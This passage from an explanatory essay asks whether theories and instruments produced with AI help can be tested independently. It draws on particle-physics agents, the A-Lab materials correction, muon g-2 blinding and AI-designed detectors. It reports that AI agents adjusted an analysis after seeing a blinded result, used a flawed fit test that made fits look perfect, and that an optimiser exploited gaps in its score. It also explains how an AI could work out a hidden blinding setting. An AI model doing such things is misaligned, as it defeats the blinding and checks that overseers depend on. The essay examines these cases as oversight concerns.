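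The anomaly triggers do less harm to independence than this suggests, because they add to the older triggers rather than replace them. If AXOL1TL misses a collision, physicists are no worse off than they would be without it. A test that uses only collisions chosen by hand-written rules doesn't depend on AI for its data selection, but AI is essential to a test that needs the collisions only AXOL1TL kept, because nobody can redo the selection.

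Using a network to select data for deletion is more worrying. ALICE has tested such a network on live collisions. It discards clusters of signals in the tracking chamber that it rates as unlikely to come from a real particle track, which reduces the number of stored clusters by up to 18%. Giacalone reports that the mass peaks of three known particles were unaffected. But an undiscovered particle that left an unfamiliar kind of track might lose some of its clusters, and checking the peaks of familiar particles would not reveal the loss.

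### Whole analyses by language model

Language models can now do the later stages too. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues gave entire analyses to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets its language model write and run programs. They posted the study in March and revised it in June with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8.

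For each analysis, the model received a prompt of a few lines naming the measurement and the data, and a written framework of the procedures and conventions that a research group would teach a new student. It used public data on real and simulated collisions from CMS and from ALEPH, an experiment at the LHC's predecessor. For the ALEPH analyses, the model could also search a library of published papers.

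Copies of the model planned each analysis, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties, reviewed one another's work and drafted a report. The framework required blinding, which means hiding the result from the analysts until the analysis is fixed, so that they can't steer it towards an expected answer. The copies could try out the finished analysis on a random 10% of the hidden data. People's only formal decision was whether to let them see the rest.

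The June version covers six such analyses, each taking roughly ten hours. They produced nine numbers that Moreno and colleagues could compare with published values, and eight were within two standard deviations. The ninth, the width of the Z boson (a quantity related to its lifetime), was 3.4 standard deviations too low. In its report, the agent attributed this to an imperfect correction for collisions that the selection had missed.

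Some of the agreement means little. The agents measured how often Higgs bosons turn into pairs of tau particles, relative to the standard theory's prediction, and got 1.20 ± 1.13. CMS's published value is 1.01 ± 0.41. The agents' uncertainty is so large that their result fits there being no Higgs bosons at all nearly as well as it fits the theory.

How the agents reached that number matters more for oversight. Their first fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. They then noticed that they had given the largest background an arbitrary 35% uncertainty, although they had already measured that background separately. Using the measurement moved the result to 1.20. The new analysis was better, but the agents made the change after seeing the first result, and it moved the result towards the expected value. Blinding is meant to prevent this, and Moreno and colleagues themselves list it among the things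 a human reviewer should look into.

In the same analysis, the agent's first test of how well the model fitted the data contained a mistake that made every fit look almost perfect. The agent eventually replaced it with the standard test, which the final fit passed only narrowly.

One of the six results was new. It maps how quarks shed energy as they turn into jets, and as far as Moreno and colleagues know, nobody had measured this before in collisions of electrons and positrons. An early draft overstated what the result ruled out, and the reviewing agents caught the error. Because there is no earlier measurement to compare the result with, the team calls it a candidate for others to check.

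Moreno and colleagues present the analyses as evidence of what agents can do, not as scientific results, and they have not vetted all of them to the standard of their own published work. They don't claim that agents can handle every kind of analysis or should replace physicists. They ran each analysis once, so they can't say how much the results would vary. When they repeated the Higgs measurement once with each of two other models, one answer was negative, though its uncertainty was large enough that it was still compatible with the theory. They warn that an analysis with a subtle error may be worse than none, because people will trust it.

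On the three-step scale, the analysis link in this study is AI replaceable. Physicists had already made most of these measurements themselves, and the data are open to anyone. Claude did not help build the detectors or choose which collisions to record.

Other groups keep people more closely involved. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI agent repeat a published simulation study for a proposed collider. They fixed the definitions and random seeds before comparing the results, and a person had to approve every change to the main production. The agent's values came within about 2% of the published ones. The team told the agent not to use the published values, but no technical barrier stopped it from looking them up.

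Grosso and colleagues point out that mathematicians can check an AI system's proof with Lean, which either accepts or rejects it, but physicists have no comparable tool for checking a data analysis. Whether an analysis is right is a matter of probability, and sometimes becomes clear only in hindsight. They argue that as analyses grow more complex, verifying an agent's work becomes as hard as doing the work by hand.

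### A-Lab's 41 compounds

In materials chemistry, people have already had to publicly correct an AI system's analysis. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted (71%). The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. Robots mixed and heated the powders and put the products in an X-ray machine, and machine-learning software identified each product. If less than half of a product was the target compound, A-Lab could try another recipe.

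The identification relied on powder X-ray diffraction. The regularly spaced atoms of a crystal scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, so each structure gives a pattern of peaks. To identify a powder, chemists calculate the pattern of a candidate structure and adjust the structure's details until the pattern fits the measurements as closely as possible, a procedure called Rietveld refinement. A good fit doesn't prove the identification, because different structures can have almost the same pattern, so chemists also have to check whether an already known material would fit as well.

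Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected soon after the paper came out. He told Chemistry World (2024) that the software's refinements were at a "completely novice human level". Palgrave and Leslie Schoop of Princeton then led a re-analysis of all 41 compounds, plus two that A-Lab had made with human help. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that none of the 43 was new.

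The most common problem was disorder. The predicted structures give each kind of atom its own set of positions, but in many real crystals two similar metals share one set at random. Standard calculations model this poorly, and the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds. Leeman and colleagues found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes, and chemists already knew of a disordered version of each.

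One example is Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed human help. If the magnesium and nickel atoms had separate positions, as the database predicted, the pattern would have an additional peak near 21 degrees, but it had none. It looked like the pattern of an ordinary, long-studied blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. The spacing of the atoms also matched the recipe. The repeating unit of the crystal is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in A-Lab's product. The product is therefore (4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26 of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, close to the 0.25 expected for a blend with one nickel atom to every three of magnesium.

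Five other compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues found other errors. In 18 of the 36 cases, the calculated pattern fitted too badly to be evidence for anything. In eight, the structure used in the analysis differed from the predicted one. By their count, A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, or 5%, and other chemists had already reported all three.

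The neglect of disorder is an example of a shared error. The calculations left out disorder, so the database contained predicted ordered compounds that were really known disordered ones. The search for novelty missed this because it used the same database to identify which compounds were only theoretical. The analysis of the X-ray patterns often didn't allow for a disordered product either. Because the same omission affected the prediction, the choice of targets and the verdict, a false prediction could go undetected.

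Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he thought confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve on its own.

In an *Author Correction* published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that they had re-analysed the patterns by hand and that referees had reviewed the work. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's new title is *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

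A-Lab's team counts 36 successes and Leeman and colleagues count no discoveries, largely because they define success differently. For A-Lab's team, a synthesis succeeds if the target makes up most of the product, even in a partly disordered form, and was new to the platform. For Leeman and colleagues, a new material must differ from every known one, and the data must fit it better than they fit any known material. A-Lab's definition is reasonable for judging whether a robot can follow a plan, but the original title claimed discovery, and Leeman and colleagues' definition is the right one for that claim.

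The definitions don't explain the whole disagreement. Leeman and colleagues thought half of the 36 fits were too poor to support any conclusion, while A-Lab's team now says the platform was right in most of those cases. People did the team's re-analysis, but their own claim was in question, so the referees' review is an important part of the evidence.

### Thirty-four predictions put to the test

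A group at the University of Florida has since tested database predictions by the stricter standard. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) describes the group's attempts to make 34 compounds, each containing three elements. The group chose them from the Materials Project and two similar databases, which listed them as stable or nearly stable. Stable here means that no mixture of other substances with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy.

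The group used arc melting, in which an electric arc melts pieces of the elements together under argon. They melted each sample three to five times, for 15 to 30 seconds each time, and heated some samples for another week at 1,000 °C. They then identified the products by X-ray diffraction.

| Outcome | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure formed | 6 |
| Another ordered structure of the same composition formed | 2 |
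| A disordered version of the predicted structure formed | 10 |
| A different disordered structure formed | 1 |
| The sample separated into several other substances | 11 |
| The predicted structure was absent and the product unclear | 4 |

Only eight targets formed an ordered compound of the right composition, and chemists had already reported three of those. One of the three was in the main reference database of crystal structures, although the Materials Project still labelled it theoretical. Of the 34, only GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si were entirely new compounds.

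These failures are mainly evidence of a weakness in quantum-mechanical calculation, not in AI. Most of the predictions rest on density functional theory, an approximate way of calculating the energy of electrons in a material. The databases apply it to perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but laboratories make their samples at high temperatures, which favour disorder. AI systems that learn from such calculations can have the same weakness, and Leeman and colleagues noticed similar problems in the small part of GNoME's predictions that they examined.

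Machine learning did help to choose some of the targets. For eight of the 34, the Florida group used a neural network that estimates the probability of disorder from a compound's composition, and kept only compounds with a probability below 20%. Five of these eight formed an ordered compound, compared with three of the other 26. However, chemists already knew three of the network's five, and all three entirely new compounds came from the other 26 targets. The network was trained on compounds that people had already made, so it may be better at identifying compounds similar to known ones than at finding anything new. The two groups of targets also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

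After the experiments, the group found a rule that would have picked out all eight successes. Eleven of the 34 targets fit the rule because they had a low estimated probability of disorder, lay below the stability threshold in one of the databases, and had a structure that another machine-learning model predicted would be stable against small vibrations. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the group derived the rule from these same results, so it still needs a test on new compounds.

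Careful selection of compounds can help. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that kept to one well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it attempted.

The Florida group also used Claude to write some of the analysis code, run refinements as instructed and search the literature, but AI was replaceable in this analysis. The group identified the substances by hand before running an automated search, made the final choice of every structure itself and published its data and fits.

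### What made the corrections possible

Chemists were able to correct A-Lab's results from the published X-ray patterns, even without the original data files. Leeman and colleagues traced the plots in the paper's supplement. Their software had trouble reading the dots that marked the measurements, so they traced the calculated curve and the residual (the measured values minus the calculated ones) and added the two together. The result was worse than the original data but good enough for testing other structures. If A-Lab had published only a list of compounds and a fit score for each, outsiders would have had to make the compounds again to check them.

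The methods' low cost also helped. Powder diffraction is routine in chemistry departments, and the Florida group chose arc melting because it is fast and inexpensive. Neither method needs an AI system. But they have limits. In two of the Florida samples, the predicted structure differed from a disordered one only in the arrangement of iron and cobalt, which scatter X-rays almost equally, so the peaks that would have distinguished the two structures were at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak.

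Finally, the corrections depended on people who could read the patterns. A single fit score can change about as much for a missing peak as for a slightly misshapen one, but a missing peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong. Chemists know which peaks a structure must produce and which known substances are likely to form from the same ingredients.

CMS has plenty of experts, but they can't re-examine a collision that the trigger rejected, and no other laboratory has a collider that could repeat the experiment. So the experts have to test the trigger in advance, with known particles and random samples.

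The correction of A-Lab's results was slow, even under favourable conditions. The laboratory made its compounds in 17 days, but the official count did not change until about 26 months after publication. At its original pace, A-Lab could have attempted about 2,700 more targets in those 26 months.

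## Can precision measurement expose a false theory without AI's help?

A precision test depends on the residual between a measured value and a predicted one. Either value can be wrong, so each needs an error budget, which lists everything that could disturb it and by how much. If the measurement has uncertainty σₘ, the prediction has uncertainty σₚ, and their errors are unrelated, the uncertainty of the residual is

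σ = √(σₘ² + σₚ²).

Physicists judge a residual, the difference between the measured and predicted values, by comparing its size with its uncertainty, σ. An AI system that can't touch the apparatus can still change the residual by changing the prediction.

### Rayleigh's heavy nitrogen

In the early 1890s chemists believed that air stripped of its oxygen, water vapour and carbon dioxide was only nitrogen. Testing this took no difficult calculation, because pure nitrogen should weigh the same wherever it comes from.

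The physicist Lord Rayleigh prepared nitrogen in two ways. In one, he passed air over red-hot copper, which took up the oxygen. In the other, he bubbled the air through ammonia first, so that the oxygen combined with the ammonia's hydrogen and some of the nitrogen came from the ammonia. The second gas was lighter by about one part in a thousand. In *Density of Nitrogen*, an 1892 letter to *Nature*, Rayleigh asked chemists for suggestions.

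Rayleigh then widened the gap about fivefold by using oxygen instead of air in the ammonia method, so that all the nitrogen came from ammonia. In an 1895 lecture, he listed the weights of gas that filled the same glass globe. Nitrogen from air weighed 2.3103, 2.3100 or 2.3102 grams, depending on which of three substances had removed the oxygen. Nitrogen from chemical compounds averaged 2.2990 grams. The gap of 0.0112 grams, or about half a percent, was nearly 40 times the spread among the samples from air.

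The balance had errors of its own. For example, the globe shrank slightly when Rayleigh pumped it empty, so the surrounding air buoyed it up less. But this error was almost the same for both gases, so it hardly changed the difference between their weights.

The weights showed that something was wrong but didn't identify the cause. The chemical nitrogen might have contained a lighter gas, most likely hydrogen. Rayleigh added hydrogen to the heavier gas, purified it in the usual way and found that its weight hadn't changed, so the purification would have removed any hydrogen.

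That left the air as the remaining explanation. The American Physical Society's *Lord Rayleigh and the Discovery of Argon* describes how Rayleigh used electric sparks to remove the nitrogen, leaving about a cubic centimetre of gas that reacted with nothing and showed no trace of nitrogen's spectrum. The chemist William Ramsay removed the nitrogen with red-hot magnesium and collected enough of the remaining gas to study its properties. They announced the new gas, argon, in August 1894.

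The original weights give a good estimate of the amount of argon. An argon atom has 1.426 times the mass of a nitrogen molecule, so if a fraction x of the supposed nitrogen is argon, the gas is heavier by a factor of 1 + 0.426x. A gap of 0.49% gives x = 1.1%, close to the modern figure of 1.2%.

### Two frequencies and a hidden clock

Most established theories in physics have passed much finer tests than Rayleigh's. One of the finest concerns the muon, a heavier, short-lived relative of the electron that behaves like a tiny magnet. The number g describes the magnet's strength. The simplest quantum theory gives g = 2, but particles that briefly appear and vanish around the muon raise it by about 0.1%. Physicists quote the excess as a = (g − 2)/2. Undiscovered particles would contribute too, so a difference between the measured and predicted values of a could expose a gap in the Standard Model,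 the accepted theory of particles and forces.

Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, describe how the Muon *g*−2 experiment at Fermilab measured *a*. Muons circled in a magnetic ring 14 metres across. If *g* were exactly 2, a muon's magnetic axis would keep pointing along its direction of travel. Because *g* is slightly larger, the axis rotates ahead of the direction of travel, gaining a full turn every 4.37 microseconds. A decaying muon tends to emit its positron along the axis, so the number of high-energy positrons reaching the detectors rose and fell with the same period. The frequency of this oscillation is proportional to both *a* and the strength of the magnetic field. The team measured the field from the frequency at which protons in water turn in it, then calculated *a* from the ratio of the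 two frequencies.

In the experiment described in *Detailed Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2024), two people outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the positrons to a secret frequency between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz, instead of 40. The paper thanks the two, Greg Bock and Joe Lykken, but doesn't list them as authors. The secret range was 50 parts per million wide, while the disagreement with theory was only about 2 parts per million, so analysts couldn't tell whether a choice moved the result towards the theory or away from it. Each of the five analysis teams also had its own hidden offset in software.

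A hidden clock setting is harder for an AI analyst to discover than an offset stored in a file, but not impossible. A clock that is wrong by 50 parts per million drifts by about four seconds a day. If the data also carried time stamps from an ordinary computer clock, the analyst could work out the setting from this drift, so the experiment would have to withhold the time stamps too.

### More precision, more corrections

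The muon team had to correct the raw ratio for seven effects. These are the corrections for the last three years of data, in parts per billion (ppb):

| Effect | Change in a | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Electric fields that focus the beam | +347 | 27 |
| Up-and-down motion of the muons | +175 | 9 |
| Magnetic pulses from the magnets that steer muons into orbit | +37 | 22 |
| Magnetic disturbance from the pulsed focusing plates | +21 | 20 |
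| Faster muons living longer | +26 | 27 |
| Changes in which muons the detectors see best | −33 | 15 |
| Muons lost from the beam | 0 | 2 |

The corrections total 572 ppb, allowing for rounding. Corrections of this size would hardly have mattered in CERN's last muon experiment, in the 1970s, which had an uncertainty of 7,000 ppb. Fermilab's last three years of data had an uncertainty of 139 ppb, and leaving out the corrections would have made the result wrong by about four times that amount. As precision improves, physicists have to model effects they could once ignore, and AI may do some of the modelling.

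The models can also be wrong. While analysing the final data, the team found three problems in its earlier results. A detector became slightly less sensitive just after a positron hit it, the magnetic pulses varied across the beam in an unexpected way, and one correction contained a sign error. All three had shifted the result in the same direction. Fixing them moved the second batch's result by 98 ppb, almost half its published uncertainty. The team finalised these changes before revealing the last result.

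Machine learning played a small part in the frequency analysis. One of the eight analysis groups used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that learns a smooth curve from scattered points, to describe how oscillations of the beam died away. Other groups used formulas or standard curve-fitting. The final average frequency included seven of the eight analyses, and leaving out the one that used Gaussian process regression would shift it by only 3 to 17 parts per billion, depending on the batch of data.

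*Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the final result from all six years of data, which is slightly more precise than the experiment's goal of 140 ppb.

### The prediction moved

The experiment's first result was 3.3 standard deviations above the Standard Model's prediction, according to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021). Combined with an earlier experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, the gap was 4.2. Many physicists hoped that this was the first sign of a new particle. Then the prediction changed. In units of 10⁻¹¹:

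| Comparison | Measured a | Predicted a | Residual | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 measurement, 2020 prediction | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 251 ± 59 | 4.2 |
| 2025 measurement, 2020 prediction | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 261.5 ± 45 | 5.8 |
| 2025 measurement, 2025 prediction | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 38.5 ± 64 | 0.6 |

Between 2021 and 2025 the measured value rose by about 10 units and the prediction by 223. If the prediction had not changed, the gap between it and the final measurement would have passed the usual threshold for a discovery.

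Nearly all the uncertainty in the prediction comes from hadronic vacuum polarization, the effect of short-lived quarks and the particles they form. It contributes only about 7,000 of the 116.6 million units, but nobody can calculate it with pen and paper. The 2020 prediction relied on experiments that measured how often colliding electrons and positrons turn into such particles. Those experiments disagreed too much to average, especially after a Russian experiment, CMD-3, found a higher rate than earlier ones. So *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) used lattice calculations instead, in which supercomputers solve the theory of quarks approximately on a grid of points in space and time.

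The older collision data and the lattice calculations still conflict, so the muon measurement has neither exposed nor ruled out a flaw in the Standard Model. A better measurement would barely help, because even a perfect one would only reduce the uncertainty in the difference between the measured and predicted values from 64 units to 62.

*A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻→π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, November 2026) reanalyses collisions from BaBar, a Californian experiment, to measure how often they produce pairs of pions, which contribute the largest part of the effect. The result corresponds to 5,259 ± 52 units. Combining it with BaBar's 2009 analysis lowers this to 5,178 ± 41. That 81-unit drop is about a third of the residual that caused the excitement in 2021.

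Machine learning had a supporting role here too. Lees and colleagues used boosted decision trees, which combine many small classifiers trained on examples, to select background events and to identify muons when checking the detector's efficiency. But they separated pions from muons in the main sample by fitting the angles at which the particles emerged. They also hid several correction factors, each known to only one person, and revealed the rate for muon pairs, which theory predicts reliably, before turning to the pions.

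A shared error may cause some of the disagreement between collision experiments. BaBar found that Phokhara, a simulation program that several of them use, produces about 25% too many extra photons at small angles to the beams. Lees and colleagues say this raises questions about experiments that rely heavily on Phokhara. People wrote the program by hand, but a simulator trained on its output could reproduce the same error.

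### Who calculates the prediction

Whoever calculates a prediction can create or remove a residual. There is no sign that anyone did so on purpose for the muon, and several lattice groups got similar answers. But they all worked after Brookhaven had published its measurement, so they knew which answer would remove the discrepancy. One collaboration guarded against this by blinding its calculation. In *The long-distance window of the hadronic vacuum polarization for the muon g-2* (2024), five groups each analysed data that a script had multiplied by a different secret factor, and the collaboration removed the last factors only after agreeing on a method.

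An AI system that calculates what its own theory predicts would need safeguards at least as strong. People could require it to publish the prediction and its error budget before anyone reveals the measurement, and ask someone else to calculate the same number by a different method.

If the full calculation is too expensive to repeat, checking a sample may be enough. Blum, Conigli and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning techniques as noise reduction strategies in lattice calculations*, trained a neural network to estimate an expensive part of the lattice calculation. They also did the exact calculation on a smaller set of cases and added the average difference between the exact and estimated values to the network's average:

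corrected average = average of estimates + average of (exact − estimate).

If the network is always 5 units too high, the second term is −5, which cancels the error. A poor network makes the answer less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the sample is representative and separate from the training data. To guard against deception, people would have to choose the sample at random afterwards.

So far, the network hasn't helped with the main quantity in the muon prediction. After correction, the network's statistical error at large time separations was about twice that of the exact calculation. For a related calculation of particle masses, a simpler learned model cut the computing time roughly in half.

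### A working rule from the kilogram

Metrologists, who study measurement, have a stricter standard for agreement between experiments. Until 2019, a metal cylinder kept near Paris defined the kilogram. To redefine it through the Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, metrologists first needed a value for the constant that they could trust.

The two methods were very different. One uses a Kibble balance (formerly called a watt balance), which compares an object's weight with the magnetic force on a coil carrying a current. The other calculates the number of atoms in an almost perfect silicon sphere from its volume and the spacing between atoms. A badly aligned coil in the balance would therefore not affect the silicon result.

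The international committee for mass standards, the CCM (2013), set four conditions:

- At least three independent experiments, covering both methods, had to give consistent values with uncertainties of no more than 5 parts in 100 million.
- At least one had to have an uncertainty of no more than 2 parts in 100 million.
- Metrologists had to compare the weights used in the experiments with the Paris cylinder as directly as possible.
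- They had to test the procedures for using the new definition.

Both methods relied on weights that laboratories had calibrated against the cylinder through intermediate copies, so an error in those copies could have affected both. The comparison with the cylinder guarded against this. In 2014 the International Bureau of Weights and Measures found that its working copies were off by about 35 micrograms, or 3.5 parts in 100 million, which was larger than the uncertainty the committee wanted from the best experiment.

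In 2017 the committee confirmed that enough experiments had met the standard (CCM, 2017). Laboratories still can't rely on their own experiments to set the kilogram. BIPM, the international bureau, first requires at least five consistent experiments, again covering two independent methods.

The same conditions would suit a test of an AI system's theory. Researchers should have several experiments, at least two different methods and a stated uncertainty for each result. They should also list everything the experiments have in common, including any AI system that worked on all of them, and check each item separately.

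The muon measurement doesn't yet meet this standard, because Brookhaven and Fermilab used the same technique and the same ring magnet. An experiment at J-PARC, in Japan, will use slower muons and no electric focusing, so it won't need Fermilab's largest correction. Its first phase should reach a precision of about 400 ppb, or 47 units. That is much less precise than Fermilab's measurement, but enough to detect an error as large as the 2021 residual.

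### Adding a parameter

A theorist can explain away almost any small mismatch between a theory and a measurement by adding a parameter to the theory. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance r as 1/r²⁺ᵟ, where δ is a tiny number, instead of as 1/r².

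Under this law, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit moves forward by about πδ radians, or 648,000 × δ arcseconds, on each revolution. Mercury orbits the Sun 415 times a century, so δ = 43/(415 × 648,000), or about 0.00000016. The residual disappears only because Hall chose δ to remove it.

The change could be tested on the Moon, which goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century. With the same δ, the closest point of its orbit should move about 140 extra arcseconds per century. By 1903 Ernest Brown had calculated the Moon's motion accurately enough to rule this out. Einstein's general relativity later accounted for Mercury's 43 arcseconds without an adjustable parameter.

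Adding something to a theory to explain a residual isn't always a mistake. Rayleigh and Ramsay proposed argon to explain a discrepancy in weights, but they also isolated the gas and studied it, so their explanation didn't depend only on those weights.

In general, a theory that adjusts k parameters to fit n residuals leaves at most n − k independent tests. Statistical rules help keep out useless parameters. One of the muon groups, for example, added a term to its description of the beam only if the term improved the fit by a set amount. But δ would have easily passed such a rule because it accounted for a real residual, even though its explanation was wrong.

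AI makes this problem worse because it can try thousands of modified laws. Researchers should ask the system to use one residual to set the new parameter in its law, then predict another residual that nobody has measured yet.

Sometimes no second measurement is precise enough to check a theory. In most models, a heavy undiscovered particle would affect the muon's anomalous magnetic moment about 43,000 times as much as the electron's. A particle that explained the 2021 gap between the muon's measured and predicted values would therefore have shifted the electron's value by only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, less than half the uncertainty of the best electron measurement. Physicists would have needed another test, such as producing the particle in a collider.

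### How much each link relies on AI

| Link | Rayleigh's nitrogen | Muon g−2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | AI absent | AI replaceable: learned classifiers help with new collision data, and neural networks are on trial in lattice calculations |
| Choice of test | AI absent | AI absent: physicists chose the muon for its sensitivity to heavy particles |
| Apparatus | AI absent | AI absent: the essential parts are a magnet, particle detectors, water probes and clocks |
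| Data selection | AI absent | AI absent: people set the rules, and kept one odd batch that shifted the result by 24 ppb because they found no fault in it |
| Analysis | AI absent | AI replaceable: one group used a learned curve where others used formulas |

Precision measurement can therefore expose a false theory without AI's help if people can work out what the theory predicts. That may be the hardest condition to meet when the theory came from an AI system. If people need AI to derive the prediction, even a result from an instrument as simple as Rayleigh's balance would depend on the system under test.

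## Can instruments designed or run by AI test an AI's theory?

Rayleigh used a balance, an instrument thousands of years old, to find the gap in the chemists' account of air. Other false theories survive until someone builds a new instrument, as Ptolemy's did until Galileo pointed a telescope at Venus. AI systems now design instruments, and a neural network has helped run one of the most sensitive detectors in the world. If the AI that designs or runs an instrument also proposed the theory under test, its mistakes might affect the instrument too.

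Most design mistakes are fairly harmless because the instrument doesn't work and the people who build it notice. A mistake is dangerous when the instrument otherwise works normally but can't detect the one effect that would have exposed the theory as false.

### Searching for a layout

The most ambitious instrument designs by AI so far are for detecting gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from violent events such as black hole mergers. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has detectors in Louisiana and Washington State. In each detector, laser light bounces along two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave makes one arm longer than the other by less than the width of a proton, which changes the light that comes out when the two beams recombine.

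Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, looked for better arrangements of the same kinds of parts. Ten mirrors and beam splitters already allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to try one by one, so the team started from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that contains many layouts at once. A program can gradually remove a mirror from the grid by raising its transmission until it lets all the light through. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, including distances, mirror masses and laser powers. One setting of the grid's numbers reproduces Voyager, which people designed for LIGO's next generation.

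The search program, Urania, begins with thousands of settings, many of them random. For each one, a simulator called Finesse calculates S(f), the smallest stretching of space that the detector could pick up at frequency f. The score is roughly

score = average of log S(f) over 100 frequencies + penalties,

and lower is better. The penalties rise steeply if the light would overheat a mirror or overload a light sensor. Urania adjusts all the numbers in whichever direction lowers the score, keeps the improved versions and strips out parts that make no difference. The whole search took 1.5 million hours of processor time, or about 170 years on a single processor.

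Krenn and colleagues compared the results with Voyager after tuning Voyager separately for each target:

| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Better designs | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose detector | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

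(The breakdown adds up to 59 designs, although the paper's text gives a total of 50.) The average sensitivity gain for neutron stars was a factor of 4.1. A detector with that gain can pick up the same event 4.1 times as far away, so it covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³).

These gains exist only in simulation, and most were calculated without thermal noise, the jitter of warm mirror coatings. Adhikari gives a much lower estimate for the real LIGO. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, he says the AI's ideas would have made LIGO 10 or 15% more sensitive had they been available when it was built.

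The search also exploited what the score left out. When the team scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced detectors with very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies. Some of the best designs contained very short cavities between light mirrors, which turned out to have unacceptable thermal noise. The team then raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again. As with the footage in the vault example, these flaws came from optimising for the score, not from any intention to cheat.

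The score also determines which discoveries a detector can make. The team had Finesse stretch the horizontal spaces in the grid while shrinking the vertical ones, as a gravitational wave does in Einstein's theory. Some rival theories also allow waves that stretch both directions together. If such a wave arrived from directly overhead, both arms would change equally, and a detector that compares them would register nothing. When a search scores designs only on Einstein's kind of wave, the ability to detect the other kind doesn't raise a design's score. An AI that wrongly ruled out those other waves could therefore design a detector that would never reveal the error.

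Physicists are also replacing the simulator with a neural network during the search. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues trained a network on a million random designs, used it to propose better ones, checked these with the simulator Finesse and added the results to the training data. With a three-by-three grid, reaching a set sensitivity took about 32 hours using Finesse alone and less than three and a half hours using the network. Because Finesse still checks the designs, an error in the network wastes time without making a bad design look good. An error in Finesse would go undetected, since both methods rely on it.

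### Which designs have people built?

Nobody appears to have built any of the AI-designed gravitational-wave detectors, even as a small prototype. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones*, a Space.com report from April 2025, describes a few as possible upgrades to existing observatories if tests go well.

Experiments with single particles of light, called photons, are much cheaper, and at least one surprising design for them has worked. Two photons are entangled if they share one quantum state, so physicists who measure one learn about the other. In the early 1990s Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never met. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a search program called PyTheus to look for other ways, and the program returned a simpler layout that looked nothing like Zeilinger's. Krenn was convinced it was wrong.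 A separate mathematical analysis showed that the layout should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and got the predicted result, as Quanta Magazine describes.

In September 2026, Krenn, Lukas Heinrich, Jonathan Klimesch and others reviewed similar work on particle detectors and neutrino antennas in "Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence", published in *Nature*. *L'IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues* (Adrien, 2026) reports that the AI's designs matched or beat those of specialists in several of the projects, and that laboratories later built some of them. People still choose the scientific question, set the practical limits and decide how to score a design.

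KopalniaWiedzy.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja pomoże projektować eksperymenty naukowe?* reports that Krenn hopes to develop something like a universal physics simulator. The simulator would make designing experiments much easier, but one mistake in it could affect instruments in many fields.

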